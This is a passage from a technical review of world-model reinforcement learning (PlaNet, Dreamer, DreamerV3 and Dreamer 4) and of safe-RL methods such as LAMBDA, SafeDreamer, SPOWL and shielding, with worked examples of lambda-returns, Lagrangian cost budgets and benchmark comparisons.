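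| Task | What makes it hard | A3C | PlaNet | Episodes needed by D4PG relative to PlaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Long planning horizon, cart can leave the picture | 558 | 821 | 250 |
| Reacher | Reward only when the hand is at the goal | 285 | 832 | 40 |
| Cheetah run | Many joints, contact with the ground | 214 | 662 | over 500 |
| Finger spin | Contact between finger and object | 129 | 700 | 300 |
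| Ball in cup | Reward only once the ball is caught | 105 | 930 | 100 |
| Walker walk | Standing up first, collisions with the ground | 311 | 951 | 90 |

The last column averages about 200, the factor by which Hafner and colleagues report that PlaNet reduces interaction with the environment. PlaNet passed A3C's final scores on all six tasks within 100 episodes, and training took 10 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

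PlaNet's final score was lower than D4PG's on every task except cheetah, so the factor of 200 measures how quickly each algorithm reaches a level that D4PG usually goes on to exceed. The complete training runs differ by a factor of only 100, and the larger estimates presumably count from the point where PlaNet's learning curve levels off. Even a factor of 40 would matter for a physical robot, since fewer episodes mean fewer chances to break something while learning.

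Hafner and colleagues also tested which parts of the planner mattered. In one variant, the agent drew 1,000 action sequences once and took the best, without refining the distribution they were drawn from, and it did worse on all six tasks. In another, the agent learned its model from random actions instead of from episodes in which it planned. It again did worse on all tasks, and it could not succeed on cartpole, finger and walker. Random actions rarely get a walker upright, so the model has little data on walking. Similarly, a model learns about a dangerous situation only if its data contain that situation or something close to it.

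A single PlaNet agent also learned all six tasks at once, though more slowly than six separate agents. The agent received no task label, so it had to identify the task from the images.

### Training a policy inside the model

PlaNet's planner ignores everything beyond its horizon, and it repeats a full search even in situations nearly identical to many it has already searched. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) addressed both problems with the first Dreamer, which trains two networks on imagined rollouts. The actor is the policy, which maps a latent state to a distribution over actions. The critic estimates the total discounted reward that the actor will collect from a given latent state onwards.

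Dreamer begins with five episodes of random actions, then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode, in which it runs the actor with added noise. For each update, it draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps and computes the latent state at every step, which gives 2,500 starting points. It rolls out 15 imagined steps from each, for a total of 37,500 per update, with the actor choosing the actions and the prior predicting the next states. The world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn from these rollouts, so the actor cannot raise its predicted reward by changing the model.

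The first Dreamer trained its actor by calculus. The predicted reward at step 10 depends on the latent state at step 10, which depends on the earlier states and, through them, on the action at step 3. All these links are neural networks, so Dreamer can compute how a small change in that action would affect the later reward and adjust the actor accordingly. This requires random choices that pass gradients through, which Dreamer gets by writing each action as

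$$a = \tanh(\mu + \sigma\epsilon),$$

where the actor supplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution.

### Lambda-returns

To train the actor and critic, Dreamer needs an estimate of the total future reward from each imagined state. It could add up the 15 predicted rewards and use the critic's estimate for whatever follows. This takes many rewards from the model, and the random variation and prediction errors of all 15 steps enter the sum. It could instead take one predicted reward and then switch to the critic, but early in training the critic knows little. The lambda-return mixes these options. With $v_t$ for the critic's estimate at step $t$, it is

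$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big), \qquad R_H^\lambda = v_H,$$

where $H$ is the last imagined state and $c_t$ is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it predicts the end. The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the critic takes over after one step, to 1, where it takes over only at the end of the rollout. (The papers on DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 print $v_t$ in place of $v_{t+1}$. The formula here follows the definition in *Dream to Control*, which uses the critic's estimate for a later state.)

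Take a rollout of three steps with predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and suppose that the critic gives the three states that follow these rewards values of 4, 3 and 5. The first Dreamer used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Working backwards from the last state,

$$\begin{aligned}
R_4^\lambda &= 5 \\
R_3^\lambda &= 0 + 0.99 \times 5 = 4.950 \\
R_2^\lambda &= 1 + 0.99\,(0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 4.950) = 5.804 \\
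R_1^\lambda &= 0 + 0.99\,(0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 5.804) = 5.657.
\end{aligned}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the result would be 3.96, and with $\lambda = 1$ it would be 5.84. The critic learns to predict these lambda-returns, and the actor learns to choose actions that make them large.

In this example, the predicted reward contributes only 0.94 to the total of 5.66, and the critic supplies the rest. Longer rollouts reduce the critic's share only slowly. If reward arrives at a steady rate and $\gamma = 0.99$, 86% of its discounted total lies beyond 15 steps. With DreamerV3's 16-step rollouts and $\gamma = 0.997$, 95% lies beyond the rollout.

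DreamerV3 trains its actor differently. It does not send gradients back through the dynamics, but makes an action more likely if the lambda-return after it exceeded the critic's estimate, and less likely if it fell short. The actor maximises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t^\lambda - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\right) \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, s_t)\big].$$

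$S$ is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, so the same settings work whether a task's returns are around 10 or 10,000. Small returns stay as they are, because scaling them up would amplify noise in tasks where the agent has found almost no reward yet. The last term keeps the agent exploring by adding a small bonus ($\eta = 0.0003$) for the policy's entropy $\mathrm{H}$, a measure of its randomness. The critic also trains on recorded trajectories, with a lower weight, in case the rewards are hard to predict.

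### From the first Dreamer to Dreamer 4

On 20 simulated control tasks, the first Dreamer averaged 823 points out of 1,000 after 5 million simulator steps. PlaNet averaged 332, and D4PG reached 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet's average is lower than its scores in the table would suggest. The 20 tasks include some that need more foresight, and Hafner and colleagues ran PlaNet with every action repeated only twice, to match Dreamer, so its 12 planned actions covered 24 simulator steps, compared with 96 in its original cartpole runs.

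Without Dreamer's critic, an actor trained only on the rewards inside the rollout did well on tasks such as walking, where good reactions are enough, but failed at acrobot and hopper, where the reward for an action comes much later. With a horizon of 20 steps, the full Dreamer beat both this variant and PlaNet on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four. Its scores also depended much less on rollout length.

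Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on tasks from eight benchmarks. The last column lists the main algorithms they compared it with. Most are model-free, and many were tuned for their particular benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks and data | DreamerV3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 games, 200 million frames | Better than MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
| ProcGen | 16 games with random levels, 50 million frames | Better than PPG and Rainbow |
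| DMLab | 30 tasks in 3D scenes, 100 million frames | Better than IMPALA and R2D2+ with ten times more data |
| Atari100k | 26 games, 400,000 frames (2 hours of play) | Better than all but EfficientZero |
| Robot control from vectors | 20 tasks, 1 million steps | Level with DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
| Robot control from images | The same 20 tasks, 1 million steps | Better than DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |
| BSuite | 23 environments in 468 configurations | Better than Boot DQN |
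| Minecraft | 100 million steps | Diamonds in all ten training runs |

It also beat PPO, which was run with its own fixed settings, on every benchmark. Larger versions of the model, up to 400 million parameters, scored higher and needed less data. None of the eight benchmarks has a separate cost signal, so the results do not measure how often the agent did something dangerous while earning its score.

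The Minecraft result attracted the most attention. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or craft a series of 12 items, starting with wood, in a world that is different in every episode. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this without human recordings or a designed curriculum, and it trained for nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT had learned from human play and then trained on 720 processors for the same time. The setup made the task easier for DreamerV3 by letting it break blocks faster than normal and craft items with single commands. Although DreamerV3 found a diamond in every training run, it does so in only occasional episodes according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), possibly because the RSSM does not remember enough over long periods.

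DreamerV3 learned by playing the game, and died in it while learning, whereas Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings. Dreamer 4's training has three phases. In the first, the tokenizer and the transformer learn to predict video. In the second, Hafner and colleagues add inputs that state the current task, along with a reward head and a policy head. The policy head learns to imitate the recorded player by predicting the current action and the next eight. The parts of the transformer that predict video cannot read the task inputs, because otherwise the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, whatever the agent does.

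The third phase is reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. It freezes the transformer and trains only the policy and a new value head, the critic. Each rollout continues a piece of recorded play, and the value head learns from lambda-returns. The policy update uses only the sign of the difference between the lambda-return and the value estimate, so tasks with large rewards cannot dominate the others. A further term penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. This penalty matters for an offline agent because its model was trained only on what the recorded players did, and the agent can't check predictions about anything else.

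The resulting policy's diamond rate of 0.7% is low, but the task takes more than 20,000 consecutive mouse and keyboard actions, without the crafting commands that DreamerV3 used. Dreamer 4 also did substantially better than VPT's offline agent while using about a hundredth of the data. Learning from recordings avoids trial and error in the real environment during training, but the policy can still make its first mistakes there after deployment.

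### Comparing the two uses of a model

Online planning takes more computation than a learned actor when the agent acts. PlaNet needs 120,000 latent steps for each decision, whereas Dreamer updates its latent state once and runs the actor once. Dreamer predicts latent trajectories during training instead, but it still uses fewer latent steps overall. With actions repeated twice, PlaNet's search takes 60 million latent steps for each episode it collects, while Dreamer's 100 updates per episode take 3.75 million. Dreamer also computes gradients through its steps, so each one takes more computation and the overall saving is smaller than the difference in step counts. Hafner and colleagues found that a million simulator steps took PlaNet 11 hours and Dreamer 3.

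A robot among moving people has to decide within a fraction of a second, which favours a trained policy. V-JEPA 2-AC would be far too slow for this because it takes 16 seconds to plan each action.

Both kinds of agent use the posterior to process every new image, but they respond to it differently. If a door that has always been open is closed, a planner can immediately find another route, as long as the model predicts what a closed door does. The actor's response depends on whether its imagined rollouts included closed doors or something similar enough. If an engineer changes the quantity to be maximised, a planner also adapts immediately, while an actor needs more training because its weights were trained for the old objective. This makes planning attractive for safety, where an operator may want to tighten a limit without retraining the agent.

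The critic is both the main strength and the main weakness of background planning. It lets Dreamer account for rewards beyond its prediction horizon, which PlaNet ignores because it has no critic. But the critic learns from targets that contain its own estimates, so its errors can compound, and DreamerV3 needs extra measures to keep it stable. The critic is also harder to check than the model. A predicted state can be checked against a new image within a few seconds, while an estimate of reward over hundreds of steps can stay wrong for a long time.

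Designers can combine planning with policy learning. Hafner and colleagues already suggested adding a value function to PlaNet's planner to account for rewards beyond the planning horizon. TD-MPC2 pairs a policy network with planning at every decision. *DreamerNav*, a 2025 paper on indoor robot navigation, names TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 as the two leading approaches to world models, so neither planning nor policy learning has displaced the other.

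### Why an accurate model does not make an agent safe

PlaNet ranks action sequences by predicted reward, and Dreamer's actor maximises lambda-returns. A hazard can influence either agent only if it changes a predicted reward, the predicted end of the episode, or the critic's estimate of later reward. An agent may therefore enter a hazard even if it predicted exactly when it would do so.

Suppose the robot in the three-step rollout above enters a hazard on the third step. If the hazard neither lowers the reward nor ends the episode, the return is still 5.66. If entering it ends the episode, $c_3$ becomes 0 and the return drops to 1.28, so the actor learns to stay out. The model predicts the hazard equally well in both cases. Safety Gym's hazards neither lower the reward nor end the episode, and the formula for the return doesn't include Safety Gym's cost signal.

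Such an agent often has a reason to enter a hazard. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1 point, the direct route crosses a hazard and takes 10 steps, and the safe route takes 14. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the direct route has a discounted return of 0.970 and the safe one 0.959. The agent will therefore cross the hazard every time, for a gain of about 1%. A more accurate model makes this problem worse, because the agent can tell more reliably that the direct route is faster.

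Reward and safety overlap in many tasks. A walking robot that falls over stops earning reward, and a Minecraft player who dies cannot collect more items, so agents learn to avoid these outcomes without a cost signal. But how hard they try depends on the reward at stake, not on the harm. A robot that has nearly finished its task has little reward left to lose, so it will take risks that it would have avoided at the start, even if a collision would do the same damage.

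## Adding predicted costs to planning

To avoid hazards that don't affect the reward, an agent has to predict cost as well as reward. Several world-model agents do this with a cost head and a cost critic. They then try to maximize predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within a budget.

### The cost head and the cost critic

The cost head is a small network that predicts the cost of the current step from the latent state, $c_t \sim p(c_t \mid h_t, s_t)$. Training adds $-\ln p(c_t \mid h_t, s_t)$ to the world model's loss, which trains the model to encode hazards that the reward does not reflect. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) points out that without this term, any estimate of future cost would be based on a latent state that was not trained to encode cost.

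Training a world model to predict costs gives it only a weak incentive to keep safety information in its latent state, because unsafe steps are rare. If 3% of recorded steps are unsafe, a head that ignores the latent state and always predicts a 3% chance has an average loss of only 0.13 nats per step, which is the most that perfect predictions could remove. By comparison, an error of 0.05 in the brightness of the whole image adds about 15 nats. Unsafe steps also become rarer as the agent improves. For this reason, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) gives unsafe steps a higher weight in the loss of its agent, LAMBDA.

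The cost critic is a safety critic that estimates the total discounted cost the policy will incur from a latent state onwards. It learns from lambda-returns computed with predicted costs instead of predicted rewards. In the earlier three-step rollout with a reward return of 5.66, the robot enters a hazard on the third step, so the predicted costs are 0, 0 and 1. If the cost critic assigns values of 1, 1.5 and 2 to the states reached after each step, the cost return is 2.76.

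The critic's output is a discounted sum of predicted costs, but benchmark budgets are undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.995, 25 violations spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps add up to a discounted sum of only about 5, so a designer who compares the critic's output directly with a budget of 25 sets a much looser limit than intended.

Policies can also exploit errors in the cost critic. The critic's network can predict negative costs even though true costs are never negative, and a policy trained to minimise the prediction will favour actions with such errors. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a model-free agent whose cost estimate fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. Setting a minimum of zero on the critic's output prevents negative estimates.

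### Turning a budget into a price

Lagrangian methods take the constrained problem inside the model and replace the limit $J^C_\phi(\pi) \le b$ with a price on cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda_p \ge 0} \Big[ J^R_\phi(\pi) - \lambda_p \big(J^C_\phi(\pi) - b\big) \Big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_p$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away (the subscript distinguishes it from the $\lambda$ in lambda-returns). If a policy is within budget, the bracket after $\lambda_p$ is zero or negative, so the minimum is at $\lambda_p = 0$ and the policy's value is its reward. If the policy exceeds the budget, a larger $\lambda_p$ always lowers the value, and the minimum is minus infinity. The best policy in this problem is therefore the one with the highest reward within budget.

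In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda_p \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_p + \alpha\,(J^C - b)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the robot could avoid the hazard by a detour with a reward return of 5.00 and a cost return of 0.20. At a price of zero, it crosses the hazard. The detour gives up 0.66 of reward and saves 2.56 of cost, so it becomes the better choice once $\lambda_p$ exceeds 0.26.

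The table shows an invented training run with a budget of 25 and $\alpha = 0.01$, starting from $\lambda_p = 0$.

| Episode | Cost | Cost minus budget | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 55 | 30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 35 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 15 | −10 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 10 | −15 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 20 | −5 | 0.65 |

The multiplier keeps rising after cost starts to fall, and it peaks when cost reaches the budget. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary, the multiplier falls, and cost can rise above the budget again.

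LAMBDA uses a variant called the Augmented Lagrangian, which reacts faster. It adds the term $(\lambda_p - \lambda_k)^2 / (2\mu_k)$ to the bracket, where $\lambda_k$ is the previous multiplier and $\mu_k$ is a number that grows during training. (As and colleagues print $1/\mu_k$, but their update rule requires the factor of 2.) Writing $\Delta = J^C - b$ and minimising over $\lambda_p$ gives a new multiplier of $\max(0, \lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta)$. As long as that multiplier is positive, the policy pays a penalty of

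$$\lambda_k \Delta + \frac{\mu_k}{2}\Delta^2.$$

With $\lambda_k = 0.5$, $\mu_k = 0.01$ and an excess of 10, the penalty is 5.5, and one more unit of cost would add about 0.6. The penalty for each additional unit responds immediately to the excess, and the squared term penalizes large excesses disproportionately.

### Allowing for errors in the model

LAMBDA uses a Bayesian world model, a probability distribution over the weights of an RSSM, to stop the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes. It estimates this distribution with little compute by fitting a normal distribution to the values the weights take during training.

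For each update, LAMBDA draws five sets of weights for its world model and rolls the same policy forward from the same starting state under each. It then uses the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate. If the cost estimates are 12, 15, 18, 20 and 31, their average of 19.2 is within a budget of 25, but LAMBDA uses 31 and penalises the policy. Using the highest reward estimate encourages the agent to try things it knows little about, while using the highest cost estimate discourages it where any of the five models predicts danger. This protects the agent from a hazard only if at least one of the sampled models predicts that hazard correctly.

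As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks from 64-by-64-pixel images, with a cost budget of 25. They trained it for 1 or 2 million steps, depending on the task, and compared it with model-free algorithms trained for 10 million (100 million for the walking robot). Only LAMBDA stayed within budget on all six tasks, with final costs between 9.1 and 23.1. Its reward averaged 1.53 times that of PPO, which ignores cost, but only 0.75 times when the walking robot is excluded. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a model-free method, reached 0.98 times PPO's reward on the other five tasks but exceeded the budget on every one.

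Two further experiments help explain the result. In the first, As and colleagues kept the world model but replaced the learned policy with a planner that had no critics, and performance fell considerably. LAMBDA would turn on the spot until the goal came into view, while the planner, which looked only a short way ahead, often failed to find it. In the second, averaging the five models instead of taking the extremes produced policies that were less safe and collected less reward.

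LAMBDA failed to learn to push a box to a goal because the box hid the goal from the camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. It planned and handled costs the same way in both versions, so the failure came from the agent's inability to see the goal.

### Measured cost and imagined cost

The multiplier can follow the cost that the model predicts or the cost that the agent actually incurs. *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (SLAC), by Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019), provided a simple setting for comparing the two. SLAC learns a stochastic latent model but uses it only to summarise observations. Its critic and policy learn from recorded experience, without imagined rollouts.

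*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) extended this to Safe SLAC by adding a cost prediction to the latent model, a safety critic $Q^c(s, a)$ that estimates future cost after taking action $a$, and a Lagrange multiplier. With the multiplier set from the safety critic, the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy. In that setup, an error in the critic affects both which actions the policy treats as dangerous and how heavily cost counts against reward. Hogewind and colleagues therefore set the multiplier from the real cost of each training episode.

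Safe SLAC took 10 hours and 14 minutes to train for a million steps, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA. It earned more reward than LAMBDA on several tasks, partly because it used more of the permitted cost. On the walking task it went slightly over the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made it much safer but reduced its reward.

Shmueli and Shperberg give a theoretical reason for using measured cost. They prove that the gap between imagined and real cost is the sum of two biases, one in the predicted cost and one in the model's next-step prediction of the remaining cost. If the cost limit is 25 and a model predicts only 70% of the true cost everywhere, a multiplier driven by imagined cost stops rising when real cost is still about 36. One driven by measured cost keeps rising until real cost falls to 25.

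Shmueli and Shperberg's agent, CA-MAMBA, extends cost prediction to teams. In simulated StarCraft battles, where the cost is the loss of units, it had lower cost than two model-free methods in 23 of 24 combinations of task and limit. With equal amounts of experience, however, no method achieved zero casualties, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 looser limits. On a separate robot-control task, the weight on cost rose too slowly to meet a tight limit, although the same model met it when cost and reward had equal weight. When cost had five times that weight in StarCraft, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

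### A planner with a cost limit

SafeDreamer adds a cost head and a cost critic to DreamerV3. Two of its three variants plan online with the constrained cross-entropy method, which differs from PlaNet's search mainly in how it picks the best action sequences.

SafeDreamer samples 500 sequences of 15 actions in each of six rounds, and can add sequences from a policy trained for reward alone. For each sequence, it adds up the predicted costs and scales the total to a whole episode of $L$ steps:

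$$J^{C'}_\phi = \frac{L}{15}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+14} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, \hat{c}_\tau.$$

A sequence counts as safe if this number is below the limit $b$. What happens next depends on how many sequences pass:

- If too few are safe, the planner considers all the sequences and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. Reward plays no part.
- If enough are safe, the planner drops the others and keeps the safe sequences with the highest predicted reward.

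Suppose the robot is heading for a hazard and the planner requires 100 safe sequences, but only 20 pass in the first round. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, most of which brake or turn away. The next round samples around these, and 300 pass. The planner then ranks the 300 by reward, and the plan shifts towards the fastest way round the hazard. After the last round, the planner samples a sequence from the final distribution and executes its first action.

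With $b = 2$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the predicted costs over 15 steps must add up to less than 0.03. The cost of a single step that the model confidently places inside a hazard scales up to as much as 67, compared with the limit of 2. In the image tasks, Huang and colleagues kept the limit above zero because the cost head predicts a small positive cost even in safe states, so no sequence would pass a limit of zero. With vector observations, they calculated the cost from the reconstructed observation instead of the cost head, so they could set the limit to zero.

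If every sequence the planner finds is dangerous, it still executes the least dangerous one, so the limit guides the search but doesn't block any of them. The planner also can't respond to a hazard beyond its 15-step rollouts. The three variants of SafeDreamer deal with this differently. Their names use the abbreviations OSRP (online safety-reward planning), BSRP (background safety-reward planning) and Lag (the use of a Lagrangian).

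| Variant | How it chooses actions | Cost beyond the rollout | What sets the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Plans online and ranks safe sequences by reward | Ignored | No multiplier |
| OSRP-Lag | Plans online and ranks safe sequences by $J^R_\phi - \lambda_p J^C_\phi$ | Cost critic | Measured cost of each episode |
| BSRP-Lag | Runs a policy trained on imagined rollouts | Cost critic | Imagined cost |

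BSRP-Lag uses the Augmented Lagrangian. OSRP-Lag uses a PID controller, a standard engineering device that also takes into account past costs and whether cost is rising. With the published settings, exceeding the cost limit by 1 is enough to raise the multiplier to its maximum of 0.1, so it acts almost like an on-off switch.

### SafeDreamer's results

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, training for 2 million steps in each of five runs. The tasks were PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1, whose names combine the robot, the type of task and the difficulty level. Across the five tasks, the BSRP-Lag version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost.

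Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself. Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's limit from 25 to 2, matching their own, and changed how often it repeats actions. They otherwise kept the settings that As and colleagues chose for a limit of 25. LAMBDA also builds on the first Dreamer, so it lacks DreamerV3's improvements to the world model.

The best variant depends on the task:

- **Moving obstacles.** On PointButton1, OSRP earned more than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it predicts the gremlins' movements afresh at each decision.
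- **Precise pushing.** On PointPush1, the best technique is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. BSRP-Lag learned this over many imagined rollouts, while OSRP and OSRP-Lag had difficulty finding it with a few hundred short sequences per round.
- **Dense obstacles.** On PointGoal2, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP because its critic counted costs beyond the planning horizon.

Accurate predictions over a short horizon are not enough to keep a planner safe. Huang and colleagues gave a similar planner the true simulator but no critics, and it struggled to stay safe on PointButton1. Because the simulator is slow, the planner sampled only 150 sequences per round, and this small sample may also have contributed.

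BSRP-Lag also did well outside these five tasks. On a racetrack with barriers, it had a cost of 0.43 per episode and scored 25.3 points, while DreamerV3 had a cost of 56.4 and scored 32.2. In a different racing game, where skidding incurs a cost, it reduced the cost from 580 to 0.04 and lost less than 2% of the reward. In a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests, but with a cost of 2.2 per episode.

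### Why cost labels alone were not enough

Huang and colleagues also changed parts of the world model to see what cost prediction depends on. When they removed the reconstruction loss on PointGoal1, the reward rose more slowly and the cost failed to fall. The model still had its cost head, so the labels marking unsafe steps did not give the latent state enough information about hazards, and the agent also needed to learn from the images.

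On PointGoal2, a larger stochastic state led to a larger reduction in cost. The standard SafeDreamer has 48 categorical variables with 48 values each, or 2,304 entries, more than twice DreamerV2's 1,024. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost loss may also have helped. Huang and colleagues plotted these results but gave no table of final costs, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

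*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) found the opposite with its agent, SPOWL. Adding a decoder did not make SPOWL safer, and it substantially reduced the reward. The most likely explanation is that SPOWL reads lidar, whereas SafeDreamer used camera images in the ablation. Reconstruction seems to help when the safety-relevant variables are hard to find in the observation, and otherwise to use capacity that the agent needs for its task.

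### Results since SafeDreamer

SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2 and plans three steps ahead. Latyshev and colleagues found that fixed cost limits work badly in planning. Early in training, the policy is unsafe and the cost critic's estimates are high, so a strict limit rejects nearly every plan and the agent stops exploring. If the planner leaves out the critic, a limit of 1 over three steps still permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

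SPOWL instead uses a limit that depends on its current policy. It simulates several rollouts of that policy, averages their reward and cost, and searches for plans with at least as much reward and no more cost. It executes a plan's first action only if the critics' estimates of reward and cost are no worse than for the policy's own action. For its cost targets, it averages an ensemble of critics. Taking the maximum, as LAMBDA does across its models, overestimated cost and led to worse policies, while taking the minimum led to dangerous violations.

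Latyshev and colleagues trained SPOWL, SafeDreamer and the unconstrained TD-MPC2 for 5 million steps on vector observations. Each cell gives the final reward and then the final cost per episode.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
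| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

SafeDreamer's zero costs here are less impressive than they look, because robots in these tasks start in a safe place and one that never moves also has almost no cost. Its rewards of 0.1 and 1.1 suggest that its robots barely moved. However, the comparison comes from a competing team, and Huang and colleagues had modified the vector observations to make them easier to model. SPOWL can't process images, so the table doesn't show which agent is better with a camera.

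For camera input, the main successor is PIGDreamer (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which a different team also built on DreamerV3. During training in a simulator, its critics and its reward and cost heads have access to the true state, while the policy receives only what the robot will observe after deployment. The team reports higher reward and better safety than earlier methods on Safety-Gymnasium, and offers a proof that agents without this extra information underestimate future risk. The proof concerns the value of the best possible actions, which rises if an agent knows the true state. It applies less readily to the cost of a fixed policy, because averaging that cost over a correct belief gives the right expected cost. The benefit is more likely to come from critics that learn faster and more accurately.

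Other researchers have applied the same approach to larger models and to driving. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy that takes images and language instructions as input, and it uses a video world model to predict progress and collision risk. These studies use different observations, cost limits and training lengths, so no single ranking covers them all. The results support SPOWL as the strongest of the compared agents on lidar tasks and suggest that PIGDreamer may be the strongest on image tasks.

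### What "nearly zero cost" means

Huang and colleagues describe SafeDreamer's performance as "nearly zero-cost". They measured this in a simulator after training, averaging over ten episodes of 1,000 steps. If none of the ten episodes had a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 26% of episodes, at 95% confidence. With fifty violation-free episodes, ten from each of five runs, the upper limit would be about 6%.

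The final cost also does not include the harm done during training. In the comparison by Latyshev and colleagues, SafeDreamer finished PointGoal2 with a cost of zero but averaged 0.0221 per step over the whole of training, or about 110,000 over 5 million steps. SPOWL accumulated about 140,000 on the same task. LAMBDA's final policies met their budget of 25 per episode, but its cost during training averaged 36 per 1,000 steps. As and colleagues list safety during learning as an open problem.

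Even a policy that satisfies its budget may be unsafe at a particular step. If each collision has a cost of 1, a budget of 2 per episode allows a guaranteed collision on two steps of every episode. Rare situations have even less protection, because each situation is weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose a person steps in front of a robot once in 1,000 episodes, and the robot hits them every time. This adds 0.001 to the expected cost per episode, or 0.05% of the budget, so the multiplier would hardly change.

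*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) goes too far in claiming that its Lagrangian training ensures that a driving policy "strictly adheres" to its safety constraints. The Lagrange multiplier only penalizes average cost during training. After training, a policy such as BSRP-Lag's acts without checking the predicted cost of its next action.

Some researchers assess the safety of individual states instead of setting a cost budget. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) trains a safety predictor on the latent states of an RSSM. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) argues that a cost threshold ignores the driving context, and uses a vision-language model to score how safe each state is. These scores may still be used only as training signals. Preventing a particular unsafe action requires a shield, which checks the action before the robot carries it out.

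## Why a model of the safety-relevant variables can be enough

To judge an action in advance, a shield needs a model of where the action could lead. This model can be much smaller than the one the agent needs for its task. A delivery drone's shield must account for buildings and wind, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination. Under two conditions, a shield computed from such a reduced model blocks exactly the same actions as one computed from the full model.

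### Building a shield by solving a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield for a learning agent from a safety specification and an abstraction. The abstraction merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to safety and describes which merged states can follow which.

The main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little heating energy as possible. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The abstraction states that each second, 0 to 1 litres flow out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. Neither the specification nor the abstraction includes how heating energy depends on the water level, which nobody knows in advance and the agent has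 to learn.

The method turns both inputs, the specification and the abstraction, into automata, which are finite-state machines that update at every time step. At each step, they read the agent's action and a label, which is the part of the environment's state that the shield receives. The specification automaton enters an error state when the agent breaks a rule. It also stores any history that the rules refer to, such as the number of seconds since the valve last changed. The abstraction automaton enters an error state when the environment does something that the abstraction rules out.

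Together, the two automata define a safety game. One player, the environment, picks the next label, and the other, the system, picks the next action. The system loses if it breaks the specification while the environment is still following the abstraction. For the water tank, the game has 602 states. The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. An algorithm finds it by working backwards:

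1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark a state as dangerous if, for every action available to the agent, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states. The unmarked states are the winning region.

In the drone example, cell 4A is dangerous because the wind can carry the drone into the building in 5B whether it flies north or east. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game's graph.

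In game state $g$, after label $l$, the shield allows the actions that keep the game in the winning region:

$$\text{Allowed}(g, l) = \{a : \delta_G(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

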